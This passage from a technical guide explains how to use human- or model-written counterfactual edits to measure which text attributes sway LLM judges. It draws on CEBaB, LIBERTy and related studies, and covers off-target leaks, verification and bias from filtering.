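S-Learner fits a regression of the classifier's output on the four aspect labels, and INLP deletes the concept from the classifier's internal representation of the text. Each beat matching on at least one of the three measures. The other four methods, including the difference between group averages (the same as the naive method), did worse than matching on all three. *LIBERTy*, a later benchmark with texts written by a language model, also found that a form of matching was the best method overall.

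The result reflects the weakness of the explanation methods more than the strength of matching. On the measure that combines direction and size, matching had an error of 0.81, while random guessing had 0.94. A matched review has the right four labels but differs in cuisine, length, style and how strongly the writer felt. Like any comparison of existing texts, matching cannot adjust for properties that nobody has labeled. Matched texts are still useful as a rough check because nobody has edited them. If the edits show a large effect and well-matched real texts show none, the analyst should look for something else that the edits changed.

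### How far CEBaB applies to judges

CEBaB's texts are at most a few sentences long, and the longest in the released training data has 326 characters. A judge often reads several paragraphs, where an editor may have to make the same change in many places and keep them consistent. Abraham and colleagues endorse using the dataset only for research on sentiment analysis and tests of causal explanation methods. They measured effects on four kinds of sentiment classifier, all trained on the reviews, and did not test a judge. Food and service are also legitimate reasons for a rating and move it by one or two stars out of five, whereas many judge studies test for the influence of attributes that should hardly matter, such as tone. Smaller effects require more pairs to measure, and a leak that would be negligible beside the effect of food could account for the entire effect of tone.

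Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *LIBERTy*. CEBaB treats the difference between a real review and a worker's rewrite as the correct answer, but the rewrite only approximates what the diner would have written. A diner with a friendly waiter might have forgiven the bland food, or not written a review at all. The worker, who was not there, changes the words about the waiter and leaves the complaint about the food. An explanation method that disagrees with the human edits could therefore be closer to the truth than the edits.

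This objection is serious for CEBaB because CEBaB's concepts are facts about a visit, and the review results from those facts. It matters less when the target attribute is a property of the text itself. To learn how a judge scores an answer without its hedges, an analyst only needs to remove the hedges and change nothing else. The objection applies again if the analyst describes the result as the effect of a more confident *writer*. A more confident writer might have made different claims, and deleting "I think" from an existing answer can't show what those would have been.

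## Having a language model write the edits

A language model can follow the same written specification as a crowdworker, in seconds and for a fraction of a cent per text. This makes it practical to edit thousands of answers, or to edit the same answers under several instructions. But the same model writes every edit, so any recurring flaw in its edits affects the whole study. Most of the effort therefore goes into writing the prompt and reading the first results.

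### Writing the prompt

A good starting point is the set of prompts that Chen and colleagues published with their study of how judges respond to exaggerated scientific claims. Their editing model received one accurate sentence, the evidence behind it and the name of one kind of edit, such as removing a hedge or widening the population that the claim covers. The prompt set five constraints:

| Constraint | What it should prevent |
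|---|---|
| Add, remove or alter no facts, including numbers and names | The judge reacts to a false fact instead of the exaggeration |
| Never mention a source, as in "this study" | The claim sounds better supported, or narrower, than before |
| Keep the same register | The judge reacts to a more formal or more casual style |
| Keep the length within 10% of the original | The judge reacts to length |
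| Make only the named change | Two kinds of exaggeration get mixed |

Three details of these prompts need changing for other studies. If an edit shortens the sentence, the editor has to add length elsewhere, which is an off-target change. The 10% limit also applies to edits meant to lengthen the sentence, so those edits can test only very mild padding. The reply format already includes the statement that the editor preserved the facts, so a model that copies the format will report success whatever it did. Asking for the words that changed, as the same format also does, is more useful.

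Here is a prompt of this kind for instruction A of the confident-tone specification:

> You will receive a question and its answer. Delete every expression of the writer's own doubt from the answer, such as "I think", "maybe" or "I'm not sure, but". Repair the grammar where a deletion breaks it.
>
> 1. Keep every claim, and every qualification that belongs to a claim, such as "mostly" or "in some cases".
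> 2. Do not add facts, reasons, examples or intensifiers.
> 3. Keep the order, formatting, level of formality and spelling mistakes.
> 4. Do not add words to make up for the ones you delete.
> 5. If the answer contains no expression of doubt, return it unchanged.
>
> Return the edited answer, followed by a list of the phrases you deleted.

The fifth rule gives the model an alternative to inventing a change. The list at the end lets a program check that each phrase was in the original and is missing from the edit.

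The prompt should also state which effect the study is measuring. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) give the example of a patient with a severe cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. To isolate the effect of the cough, they asked GPT-4 to weaken it and keep the other two symptoms fixed. To include the effects of a weaker cough on other symptoms, they asked it to keep only the loss of taste fixed and mentioned that a cough could affect the throat.

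GPT-4 followed the first prompt closely. With the second, one rewrite made the sore throat clearly milder. The other barely changed it and also reworded the sentence about taste, which the prompt had said to leave alone. Gat and colleagues warn that a model may not have learned how often a milder cough goes with a milder sore throat, so its rewrites may get the total effect wrong. When the edit adds detail, the equivalent choice is between telling the editor that the answer may get longer and giving it a word count.

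### Trying it out and revising it

The first version of a prompt rarely works as intended, so the analyst should test it before editing the whole collection:

1. Run the prompt on about 30 texts that the main study will not use.
2. Read every pair side by side with the differences highlighted, before any judge has scored them.
3. Count each kind of fault, such as missed hedges, deleted qualifications or corrected spelling.
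4. Revise the prompt to address the most common fault, and run it on 30 new texts.
5. If a fault survives two or three revisions, write a program that detects it, rejects the edit and requests another.
6. Fix the prompt, the model version and the settings, edit all the texts, and record how many edits the checks rejected.

The fifth step comes from a failure in Chen and colleagues' study. They wanted longer versions of sentences that made the same claims, but the editing model padded them with phrases such as "as is often observed" and "as is well known". These phrases add claims that were not in the evidence, even though they look like filler. In 67.4% of a batch of 46 pairs, at least two of the three human readers thought that one version overclaimed. Three revisions of the prompt did not solve the problem. A program that checked each edit against a fixed list of such phrases reduced the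 figure to 10.9% in a new batch of 46 pairs.

Even with the list, the readers disagreed about the remaining edits. Some of these replaced a term with a fuller description, such as "aerosols" with "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One reader thought that 32 of the 46 edits changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. The readers' instructions did not specify whether a more precise name changes a claim, and a better prompt for the editor could not have settled that. Chen and colleagues excluded both kinds of lengthening edit from their results. They had also planned to add hedges as a harmless edit, until they noticed that a hedge weakens the claim. When a trial goes badly, the specification is worth checking as well as the prompt.

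### When a rule works better

For some attributes, a short program is a better editor than a language model. To add typos, a program can swap two neighboring letters in every twentieth word. The analyst can set the exact number of errors and leave the rest of the text unchanged, and so can compare how a judge's score changes with one error per hundred words and with five. When a language model adds the typos, the analyst doesn't control how many it makes, and the model may also correct existing ones. Programs also work well for removing bold type or converting a list of steps into bullet points.

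Rule-based edits fail when the right change depends on meaning. A program that deletes "may" as a hedge would ruin "You may use butter instead", where the word gives permission. Swapping numbers can also introduce a contradiction. If an answer recommends boiling an egg for six minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a firm one, changing "six" to "twelve" makes the answer false, but it also implies that a soft yolk takes longer than a firm one. A judge could detect that contradiction without using any facts about eggs, so a change in its score would not show whether it checks facts.

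The analyst can combine the two methods by asking a model to name the number to change and a plausible wrong value, then having a program make the replacement. This uses the model's judgment about meaning while guaranteeing that the rest of the text stays identical. It works for numbers, dates, names and most hedges. For changes that run through a whole text, such as a change of tone, the model has to write the edit, and a program can only check it afterwards, as Chen and colleagues did with a list of phrases.

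### Model-written edits on CEBaB

CEBaB can be used to test a model as an editor, because crowdworkers have already made the same edits. Gat and colleagues gave ChatGPT a restaurant review and asked it to change one aspect, such as the service, while keeping the others fixed. Like Abraham and colleagues, they measured the error as the distance between the effect of ChatGPT's edit on a classifier and the effect of the worker's edit. They also tested T5, a small language model they had trained on CEBaB's human edits, and several forms of matching, which use a different real review in place of an edit.

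The errors below are averages over 24 kinds of change, five sentiment models and three measures of distance. The last column shows the errors when the researchers averaged the results from ten rewrites or ten matches for each review.

| Source of the second text | Error with one text | Error with ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
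| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted aspect labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the target label | 0.66 | 0.54 |

ChatGPT's edits had roughly half the error of matching on aspect labels, the strong baseline in the original CEBaB comparison. The best matching method also relied on ChatGPT. Gat and colleagues trained a small model to place each review close to ChatGPT's edits of it and far from edits that changed the wrong aspect, then picked the nearest real review. Once trained, this method took 0.03 seconds per review, compared with about 2.5 seconds for ChatGPT. The extra speed matters for a system that must explain its decisions instantly, but it isn't needed for studying a judge.

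Two of the five sentiment models were versions of Llama 2 that rated the reviews in response to a prompt, without training on CEBaB, so they are the closest to a language-model judge in this experiment. For the larger one, the error was 0.25 with ChatGPT's edits (using examples) and 0.58 with matching on aspect labels, so the advantage of ChatGPT's edits does not depend on the scorer having learned from similar reviews.

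Averaging over ten edits for each review helped surprisingly little. For BERT, the simple distance between the estimates from ChatGPT's edits (with examples) and those from human edits fell only from 0.45 to 0.42. It would have fallen to about a third of its original value if the ten edits had made independent errors and nothing else had separated them from the human edit. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from something ChatGPT's ten edits share, or from the human edit.

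This limits the reach of a theorem in the same paper. Gat and colleagues prove that approximate counterfactuals always rank the effects of different attributes correctly on average. But they define an approximate counterfactual x̃ by its relation to the perfect one, x*:

f(x̃) = f(x*) + ε, where E[ε] = 0

Here f is the model's output and ε is the error caused by the imperfect edit. The second condition requires the errors to cancel out across texts. An editor that adds the same flattering filler to every text does not meet this condition, and the proof does not show that a language model meets it.

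### People and models as editors

Edits cost far less when a model writes them than when people do. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have a model rewrite 25,000 reviews twice, or 0.12 cents per rewrite. At the $0.65 that Kaushik and colleagues paid per film review, 50,000 rewrites by people would have cost $32,500. The 800 edits in the confident-tone study would cost roughly $1 with a model or $520 with people. The analyst can spend the savings on paying people to read the edits, which takes less time than writing them.

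Having more edits reduces random error but not the errors that all the edits share:

measured effect = true effect + shared leak + random error

Suppose removing hedges raises a judge's score by 2 points, but the editor also tidies every answer, which adds another 1.5 points. Suppose also that the score differences vary across pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 25,000 edits, the standard error is about 10/√25,000 = 0.06 points, but the study would estimate the effect of removing hedges at about 3.5 points, which is 1.5 points too high.

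People make errors too, but different workers tend to change different words, so one worker's favorite phrase has little effect on the average, whereas a model may use the same phrase in every edit. But a fault that comes from the instructions or the texts can affect both people's and models' edits, as when CEBaB's workers changed a review's overall verdict along with the aspect they were supposed to edit.

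A second dataset by Gat and colleagues contains examples of such habits. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite a pro-feminism tweet as a teenage girl, and the result began "OMG, like, I totally need feminism cuz". When they asked for the same tweet from a farmer, GPT-4 replaced "OMG" with "Gosh" and set the incident "out in the fields". A stance classifier that reacts to these tweets may be reacting to slang or to GPT-4's stereotypes rather than to anything typical of teenagers or farmers. ChatGPT's edits again had a lower error than the best matching method on this dataset, 0.39 against 0.59. However, GPT-4 wrote the reference edits, so ChatGPT's lower error may come partly from habits that the two OpenAI models share.

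Models write fluently, but when they edit a clumsy answer they may also smooth out sentences that they should have left alone, which is an off-target change. This is why the prompt above includes an instruction to keep spelling mistakes. Many of CEBaB's workers replaced most of a review, so whether people or models make smaller edits probably depends on the instructions.

The editor and the judge should also come from different model families. If they share a family and the judge favors that family's style, every edited text will score slightly higher for reasons unrelated to the target attribute. Chen and colleagues used three unrelated families to write the edits, check them and judge them.

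### LIBERTy: writing both versions from a causal model

A model can do well on CEBaB by editing as the workers did, which may be why T5, trained on the workers' edits, outperformed the much larger ChatGPT. Toker and colleagues built *LIBERTy* to avoid relying on human edits. They invented a small world, defined its rules and had a language model write texts about the people in it. The rules determine what would have been different if, for example, a job applicant had been a man.

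The procedure for a pair of texts about a job applicant is as follows:

1. **Write out the causal model.** Each concept, such as education, has an equation that calculates its value from its causes and a random number called noise.
2. **Create a person.** The program draws the noise, calculates the concepts in causal order and records everything.
3. **Choose a persona and a template.** The persona supplies details such as why the applicant chose this career. The template is an outline based on a real personal statement. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote both in advance.
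4. **Write the first text.** GPT-4o receives the concept values, persona and template. It runs at temperature zero, a setting at which a model always picks the most probable next word.
5. **Intervene.** The program sets one concept to a new value, keeps all the noise as it was and recalculates every concept that depends on the changed one.
6. **Write the second text.** GPT-4o receives the new values with the same persona and template. It does not see the first text.

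For education, the equation is

education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise)

with the result kept between 0 (high school) and 3 (doctorate). The other concepts are numbers too: a woman is 0 and a man is 1, the youngest age group is 0, and white is 2. Take a young white woman whose noise for education is 0.5. Her value is 0.4 × (2 + 0 + 0) + 0.5 = 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If the program changes her gender, the value is 0.4 × (2 + 0 + 1) + 0.5 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, a master's. The change then spreads through the other equations. The noise values here are made up for illustration.

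| Concept | Noise | Original | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | – | Female | Male |
| Education | 0.5 | Bachelor's | Master's |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.2 | Medium | Medium |
| Work experience | 0.1 | 2–5 years | 6–10 years |
| Volunteering | −0.35 | No | No |
| Certificates | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| Quality of the applicant | 0 | Not recommended | Potential hire |

The persona and template make the texts vary between applicants at temperature zero. Without them, GPT-4o would write the same generic text for every applicant with the same values. A higher temperature would also vary the texts, but the two versions in a pair could then have entirely different stories even though only one concept had changed.

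Toker and colleagues made three datasets in this way, with much longer texts than CEBaB's:

| Dataset | Text | What a model has to predict | Pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease detection | Forum post about symptoms | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 | 311 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | 998 | 313 |

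### Why the ranking reversed

On LIBERTy, model-written edits gave less accurate estimates than matching. Toker and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro edit the first text of each pair, and compared the effect of its edit with the effect of the text that the causal model had produced. The average error was 0.55 for Gemini's edits, 0.45 for matching on predicted concept labels and 0.34 for the best form of matching. They also tested whether each method could identify which of two changes to the same text would raise the probability of a given label more. Gemini's edits gave the right answer 49% of the time, which is close to chance, and the best matching method did so 74% of the time.

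This is weak evidence about Gemini's skill as an editor, because Gemini never saw the equations. An editor asked to make the applicant above a man will change the pronouns and perhaps the name, but has no reason to add a master's degree and several years of experience. The prompt named the concepts that might change as a result but didn't specify how. A newer model would write better prose but would still lack the information that being a man adds 0.4 to education in this invented population. A matched text can reflect that relationship because it comes from the same population.

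The size of the gap also depends on the model under study. The best matching method used a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label, and one of the five models under study was a very similar DeBERTa. For that model, matching won with 0.16 against 0.50. For GPT-4o, which rated the texts without special training and so resembles a judge, matching won by less, with 0.48 against 0.58.

The prompt for Gemini was probably not the best one either. In a trial on the CV data, telling Gemini only what to change gave an error of 0.59, and telling it to keep all other concepts fixed gave 0.54. Toker and colleagues chose a more elaborate prompt, which they describe as the best, although its error in their table is 0.57. The 0.03 difference between the last two prompts would not change the ranking, but the trial supports listing in the prompt what must stay the same.

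### What "silver" means

A "gold" answer in machine learning is one that researchers treat as correct. Toker and colleagues' second texts are gold relative to the process that generated them. That process can produce only one text x′ after the intervention when the noise, persona and template are fixed and GPT-4o runs at temperature zero. The individual effect on a model f is therefore exactly f(x′) − f(x), whereas in CEBaB the same formula only estimates it. Toker and colleagues still call their texts "silver" because both the process and the texts are synthetic.

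This exactness gives a definite answer to test explanation methods against. The invented world need not be realistic for this purpose, because a method that cannot recover known effects in a simple world deserves little trust in the more complicated real one. But the exactness depends on GPT-4o returning the same text every time, which temperature zero may not guarantee. In Chen and colleagues' study, one judge at temperature zero repeated its grade for only 41% of the items.

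The exact answer may also not be the one a judge study needs. In one pair from the interviews, changing the nurse's gender moved the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care, as the equations required, but GPT-4o also dropped the nurse's name and gave a different account of the nurse's training. In another pair, removing a slight weakness from a list of symptoms led GPT-4o to reword much of the post and add a sentence about how fulfilling the writer's job is. LIBERTy counts all of this as part of the effect, because the process produced it. An analyst who wants to know how a judge reacts to one attribute would count these other changes as leaks.

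A text may also fail to show the attribute at all. Toker and colleagues had people read a sample, and the readers found 94% of the intended concept values overall but only 85% in the CV data. An effect can be exact relative to the process even if the text doesn't express the concept.

The same problem affects LIBERTy's findings about models. LIBERTy reports that race, gender and age have less effect on the predictions of models without special training, and suggests that developers trained them to behave this way. In the CV data, changing the gender moved GPT-4o's prediction by 0.21, while the true label changed by 0.37. But those pairs can also differ in education and experience, so the smaller change may mean that GPT-4o gives little weight to degrees. The pattern also isn't uniform. In the violence data, race affected GPT-4o's predictions more than those of any of the other four models.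 To test whether a judge favors men, it is better to change only the words that reveal the applicant's gender.

### Choosing who writes the edits

CEBaB and LIBERTy disagree about model-written edits because they define the correct edited text differently. CEBaB's evidence is more relevant for properties of the text itself, such as tone, and it shows that a model can largely replace crowdworkers in editing short reviews.

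Chen and colleagues' results show that a model can make some kinds of edits much less reliably than others, even on single sentences. Among the edits that had passed automatic checks, human readers confirmed the intended change in all 25 that extended a claim to a new field and 48 of 58 that removed a hedge, but only 26 of 45 that turned a single observation into a general statement. In the other 19, the edited sentence often claimed no more than the original.

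| Target attribute | Who should write the edits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, bold type, simple bullet points | A rule | The amount is exact and nothing else changes |
| A wrong number, date or name | A model chooses the replacement and a rule makes it | The choice depends on meaning, but the rest of the text must stay identical |
| Hedging, politeness, formality, sentiment | A model, with people reading a sample | The change runs through the text, and the main risk is a shared habit of wording |
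| Length or added detail | A model with a word target, with people checking any new facts | A program can count words but cannot tell whether a new detail is true |
| Overclaims and errors of reasoning | A model, with people confirming every edit, or experts | The model may miss the target, and a non-expert may not notice |
| The writer's gender, age or job | A rule that changes the explicit mention | A model may add stereotypes |
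| A fact about the writer with all its consequences | A model working from a written causal model | Only the equations determine what else should change |

Even when a model writes all the edits, having people edit about 50 of the same texts under the same instructions is a useful check. If the judge's average score change differs between the two sets by more than chance would explain, at least one set contains unintended changes. Reading the pairs where the score changes differ most is a quick way to find them.

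## Checking what else the edit changed

Comparing a model's edits with people's can reveal that the model changed more than it was meant to. To identify what else changed, the analyst has to compare the two versions of each text directly.

### Common off-target changes

Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whichever attribute they ask it to change. Other unintended changes appear in the examples researchers publish to illustrate their methods. The film reviews below come from Reber and colleagues. The company statements come from Matera's *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), which used Llama 3 to rewrite executives' remarks and learn how their emphasis affects predicted earnings forecasts.

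| Off-target change | Target attribute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge dropped | Positive sentiment | "I think the biggest disappointment in this film was" | "The most delightful surprise in this film was" |
| Contradiction created | Positive sentiment | A rating of 2 for "the worst movie" | A rating of 2 for "the best movie" |
| Fact altered | Positive sentiment | "performance was in line with our expectations" | "performance was excellent, surpassing expectations" |
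| Fact added and register raised | Focus on the wider economy | "primarily shaped by the success of our new retail partnerships" | "reflected broader macro dynamics–particularly the uptick in consumer confidence" |
| Text lengthened | More jargon | "We have streamlined operations" (sentence of 11 words) | "We've optimized our end-to-end operational footprint" (sentence of 18 words) |

Matera's edit for confidence combines several of these. In the original, an executive says "We think our new product line will perform well" and adds that the rollout is at an early stage. In the rewrite, the product line is "already exceeding expectations". The edit removed the hedge, as intended, but also removed the caveat about timing, reported a success the original did not mention, and lengthened the text from 17 words to 23. A judge that preferred the rewrite might be responding to the better news. Matera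 prompted the model to preserve the figures, but neither version contains any, so a check on figures would not catch these extra changes.

### How a leak biases the estimate

Suppose a judge scores warmer rewrites 0.45 points higher on average. The rewrites are also 30 words longer, and the judge gives 0.01 points for each extra word. Length then accounts for 30 × 0.01 = 0.30 points, which leaves 0.15 for warmth. If the effects of the attributes add up, the general formula is

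measured difference = effect of the target + Σ (change in attribute k × points per unit of k)

where the sum covers every off-target attribute k. A leak biases the result only if the edit changes the attribute *and* the judge reacts to it. The same set of edits can therefore be adequate for a judge that ignores length and misleading for one that rewards it. If the analyst has chosen to measure the total effect of warmth, including any words it takes to be warm, those words belong in the estimate and only unnecessary padding is a leak.

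The direction of the edit determines the sign of the bias. The single-rewrite estimate always subtracts the score without the attribute from the score with it, so the rewritten text comes first in one direction and second in the other. Let ε be the number of points that a leak adds to every rewritten text:

adding the attribute: rewrite − original = effect + ε

removing the attribute: original − rewrite = effect − ε

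Suppose warmth adds 0.15 points to a score, and every rewrite also corrects typos, which adds 0.20. A study that adds warmth will estimate its effect at 0.35, while a study that removes it will estimate −0.05, wrongly suggesting that the judge dislikes warmth. A large gap between the two estimates can suggest that the edit changed something else, although the true effect can also differ between warm and cold texts. Nobody can measure ε directly, because that would require the perfect edit. Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting each text a second time to reverse the edit.

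### Confirming the target and counting the rest

The first check is whether the edit changed the target attribute. Chen and colleagues showed three readers 478 pairs of sentences in random order, without telling them which sentence was edited or what kind of edit it was. The readers chose the sentence that claimed more than its evidence supported, or answered that neither did, and quoted the words responsible. The researchers mixed in pairs with harmless edits so that readers could not assume there was always a difference. For a study of confident tone, the equivalent question is "Which version sounds surer, or do they sound the same?"

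If readers agree that an edit changed nothing, the editor needs a better prompt, but if they disagree with one another, the attribute may be poorly defined. Chen and colleagues required any two readers to agree on at least 75% of the pairs, on average, and excluded any kind of edit that fell short. They used plain agreement because kappa, a common statistic that discounts agreement expected by chance, can be low despite high agreement when most answers are the same. Their readers agreed on 97.6% of the edits that changed only the register, yet kappa was 0.324 because almost every answer was "the same".

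Next, a program measures the off-target attributes in both texts of each pair. Chen and colleagues' software already counts most of the useful ones: words, punctuation, line breaks, digits, capital letters, hedges, words such as "all" and "never", and average word length, a crude sign of register. A spelling checker can add the number of typos. The analyst should report the average *signed* change in each attribute, because the size of the changes alone doesn't show their direction. In Chen and colleagues' data, edits that broadened a claim and edits that made it more certain changed sentence length by almost the same amount (medians of 5.0% and 5.3%). But the broadening edits mostly lengthened the sentences (median +4.1%), while the others mostly shortened them (median −2.5%). A judge that rewards length would score the two kinds of edit differently for that reason alone.

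### The surface-only test

Counting finds only the leaks the analyst thought to list. A broader test is to train a simple predictor on the texts' surface features and see how much it can guess. Chen and colleagues developed this test for the labeled datasets that researchers use to validate judges. If a predictor that can't assess content can still tell which of two responses is labeled better, a judge's agreement with those labels is weak evidence that the judge assesses content.

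The researchers used three predictors, each a logistic regression, which is a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from weighted features. The first uses only the number of words, the second uses ten counts like those above, and the third uses sequences of three to five characters. They tested each predictor on texts it had not been trained on, and retrained it on shuffled labels to measure how well it could do by chance.

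| Dataset | Pairs | Preferences recovered (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 54.7% |

Chen and colleagues report a range of 55% to 67% for five datasets, but it comes from only these four, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates responses singly and has no figure for pairs. The label "surface only" is also a slight overstatement. Sequences of five characters include many whole words, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these sequences carry some content.

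RewardBench's rule against longer preferred responses shows how a control for length can fail. Choosing the shorter response is correct for 59.7% of the pairs, which is nearly as good as the best surface predictor. The rule can't have applied to every pair, since the preferred response is longer in the other 40.3%. It limited length in only one direction, so a judge could still benefit from favoring shorter responses. An instruction to make an edit "no longer than the original" has the same flaw. Even a symmetrical limit of 10% allows an editor to make every text 8% longer, so the analyst still has to check the average change in length. RM-Bench, where the predictors did worst, instead presents each pair in three different styles.

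To use the test on edit pairs, the analyst trains the predictor to identify which version is the edit. The predictor should receive both versions together. If every edit adds five words to answers that range from 50 to 300 words, length barely helps classify a single text, but the longer version in each pair is always the edit. The features should exclude the target attribute. If the edits remove hedges, for example, a predictor that counts hedges will easily identify the edited version.

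High accuracy is likely, since Chen and colleagues' predictors recovered 99.6% of the labels in a dataset where, as with edits, the label depended on how each text had been produced. High accuracy would show that the edits leave recognizable surface patterns, but not that the judge reacts to them. The features with the largest weights are the ones to investigate, for example by editing only those and scoring the result.

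### Choosing a model to verify the edits

Detecting some off-target changes, such as a new fact, requires a reader who understands the text. A language model can check every pair for these. The verifier in Chen and colleagues' study answered separate questions about whether the two sentences stated the same facts, whether one made a broader claim, what kind of edit had been made, whether either sentence mentioned a source, and whether the register matched. Separate answers are more useful than one verdict on quality because they show what to fix.

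Matera used the same model, Llama 3 70B, to write and verify the edits, and argues that a shared understanding of language makes the comparison more reliable. But if the model treats "surpassing expectations" as only a change of tone when it writes an edit, it may do the same when it verifies the edit.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, tested how the relation between writer and verifier matters. They had Qwen and Llama models rewrite news reports, film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the correct label changed, for instance from positive to negative. Other models then labeled the rewrites, and 90 people labeled samples of 45 for each writer and dataset. For each type of verifier, the researchers divided the number of times it came closest to the people's results by the number of times it was furthest away:

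| Relation of the verifier to the writer | Times closest ÷ times furthest |
|---|---|
| Different family, no extra training on the dataset | 2.17 |
| Same architecture and size, trained on a stronger model's output | 0.83 |
| Different family, trained on the dataset | 0.54 |

Accuracy on unedited texts is a poor guide to choosing a verifier. The verifiers trained on the dataset were generally the most accurate on unedited texts, but edited texts often mix words that suggest the old label with words that suggest the new one.

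Using a verifier independent of the model that wrote the edits is not enough. Even the best verifiers differed from the people by an average of 22.78 percentage points. For one set of film reviews rewritten by Qwen2.5-7B, people found that 62% of the edits had changed the sentiment, while the figures from all seven verifiers were between 84% and 88%. Those verifiers included Qwen2.5-7B itself and models from unrelated families, so they seem to share a tendency to accept incomplete edits. A sample of 45 is too small to estimate the human figure precisely, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that a fully automated process may be inadequate.

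Their experiment tested only whether the target label had changed, so the need for an independent verifier of off-target changes is an inference, but adding one takes little work. The verifier should also come from a different model family than the judge. If the two share blind spots, the verifier may reject the edits that the judge would overlook, making the judge seem more sensitive than it is.

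### Reading a sample by hand

Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a large, repeatable result that came entirely from defective texts. Judges in the study chose between a correct and a false answer about a passage. One judge, GLM-5.2, chose correctly for 96% of the English pairs but 64% of the Turkish ones. The English pairs came from a public benchmark, while another model, DeepSeek, had written the Turkish answers.

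The gap appeared with 50 items and again with 500. Ballı found it plausible that the gap came from GLM's training data, which was mostly Chinese and English. When Gemini wrote the Turkish answers instead, GLM's accuracy rose from 61% to 100%, which looked like evidence of an interaction between DeepSeek as writer and GLM as judge.

Then Ballı read about twenty of DeepSeek's answers. The software had limited both writing and judging to five tokens (words or pieces of words). Five tokens are enough for a judge to answer "A" or "B", but the limit cut the false answers to an average of 2.1 words. In 81.0% of the items, the false answer was the start of a phrase such as "of course". In another 12.2%, it repeated the correct answer word for word, so the two options were identical. The rest were fragments. After Ballı raised the limit for writing to 300 tokens and told DeepSeek to omit conversational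 openings, 98.8% of the answers were valid and GLM chose correctly in all 80 test items.

The larger sample had only made a wrong number more precise. Changing the writer was misleading because Gemini's answers came through a different part of the software, which had no five-token limit, so the experiment changed both the writer and the limit. Ballı's other measurements had covered only the judges' choices, not the texts.

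An edit is easier to check than Ballı's answers because there is an original to compare it with. A program can flag edits that are identical to the original or half its length. In a separate test, Ballı used a rule to change a number in each of 50 sentences and deliberately made it skip some. Comparing the strings caught all 20 unchanged sentences at no cost. When a model writes the edits, though, this comparison can show only that the text changed, so someone has to judge whether the change was right.

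Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 texts for every combination of writer, language and prompt before calculating any results. If a fault affects a share p of the texts, the number needed to see at least one case with probability C is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 99% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a reader needs to check 13 texts if the fault affects 30% of them, 44 if it affects 10%, and 90 if it affects 5%. The confident-tone study has two instructions, so a reader would need 30 to 40 pairs in total for a basic check, and 180 to be nearly sure of finding a fault that affects 5% of the edits under each instruction.

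The formula assumes that readers recognize the fault when they see it. Reber and colleagues warn that reading works well for confirming that the target changed but less well for finding off-target changes. A corrected typo or a slightly smoother sentence looks trivial in one pair, even if the same kind of change occurs in every pair and raises every score, so reading can't replace the counts and the surface-only test.

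### Discarding bad pairs

When the checks find bad edits, the obvious remedy is to drop them, because keeping edits that failed to change the target biases the average effect toward zero. If the true effect is 2 points and one edit in five changes nothing, the measured average will be 1.6.

But dropping edits can introduce a different bias, because the ones that pass may not be typical. Chen and colleagues once kept an edit only if the verifier classified it as making a claim stronger. The verifier rejected all 12 edits that had made a claim more certain and passed the other checks. Each time, its output mentioned the change but described it as unimportant. Keeping this rule would have left only those certainty edits that a language model could easily detect, making the judges look better at detecting them. The researchers now record the verifier's classification but let people decide whether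 the edit made the claim stronger.

Suppose 40% of the edits are obvious and raise a judge's score by 4 points, while 60% are subtle and raise it by 1. The average effect is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 points. A verifier that passes only the obvious edits would raise the estimate to 4. Matera's procedure could overestimate the effect in this way, because it keeps an edit only if the verifier rates the change "clear and evident".

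Filtering can also change which texts the result applies to. If edits of long answers fail more often, the remaining pairs will mostly be short. Chen and colleagues discarded 24.2% of their pairs before anyone read them, mainly for exceeding the length limit. They recorded the reason for each rejection but not the kind of edit, so nobody can tell whether some kinds of edit lost more pairs than others.

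It is better to retry a failed edit a fixed number of times before dropping the pair. The analyst should set the rules for dropping pairs before the judge runs and base them only on the texts, not on the scores. The results should include the number of pairs dropped for each kind of text and edit, and the average effect before and after filtering.

### Adjusting by regression

The alternative is to keep all the pairs and correct for the leak statistically. For length, the analyst fits the line

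dᵢ = τ + β Lᵢ + eᵢ

Here dᵢ is the score difference for pair i, Lᵢ is the number of words the edit added, and eᵢ is random error. The slope β estimates the change in score per extra word, and τ is the expected difference for an edit that adds no words. In the warmer-rewrites example, a regression with no estimation error would give β = 0.01 and τ = 0.45 − 30 × 0.01 = 0.15.

This works badly if the edits all add about the same number of words. If every rewrite adds between 28 and 32 words, for example, no pair has a length difference near zero, so τ is an extrapolation.

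The adjustment can also remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure, because an editor who adds more words probably adds more warmth too. Suppose each extra word tends to bring warmth worth 0.005 points. The regression can't separate this from the effect of length, so it estimates β as 0.015 and subtracts 30 × 0.015 = 0.45 points. The adjusted effect of warmth is then zero, although the true effect is 0.15. It is safer to estimate β from separate edits that change only length, and use that estimate in the adjustment.

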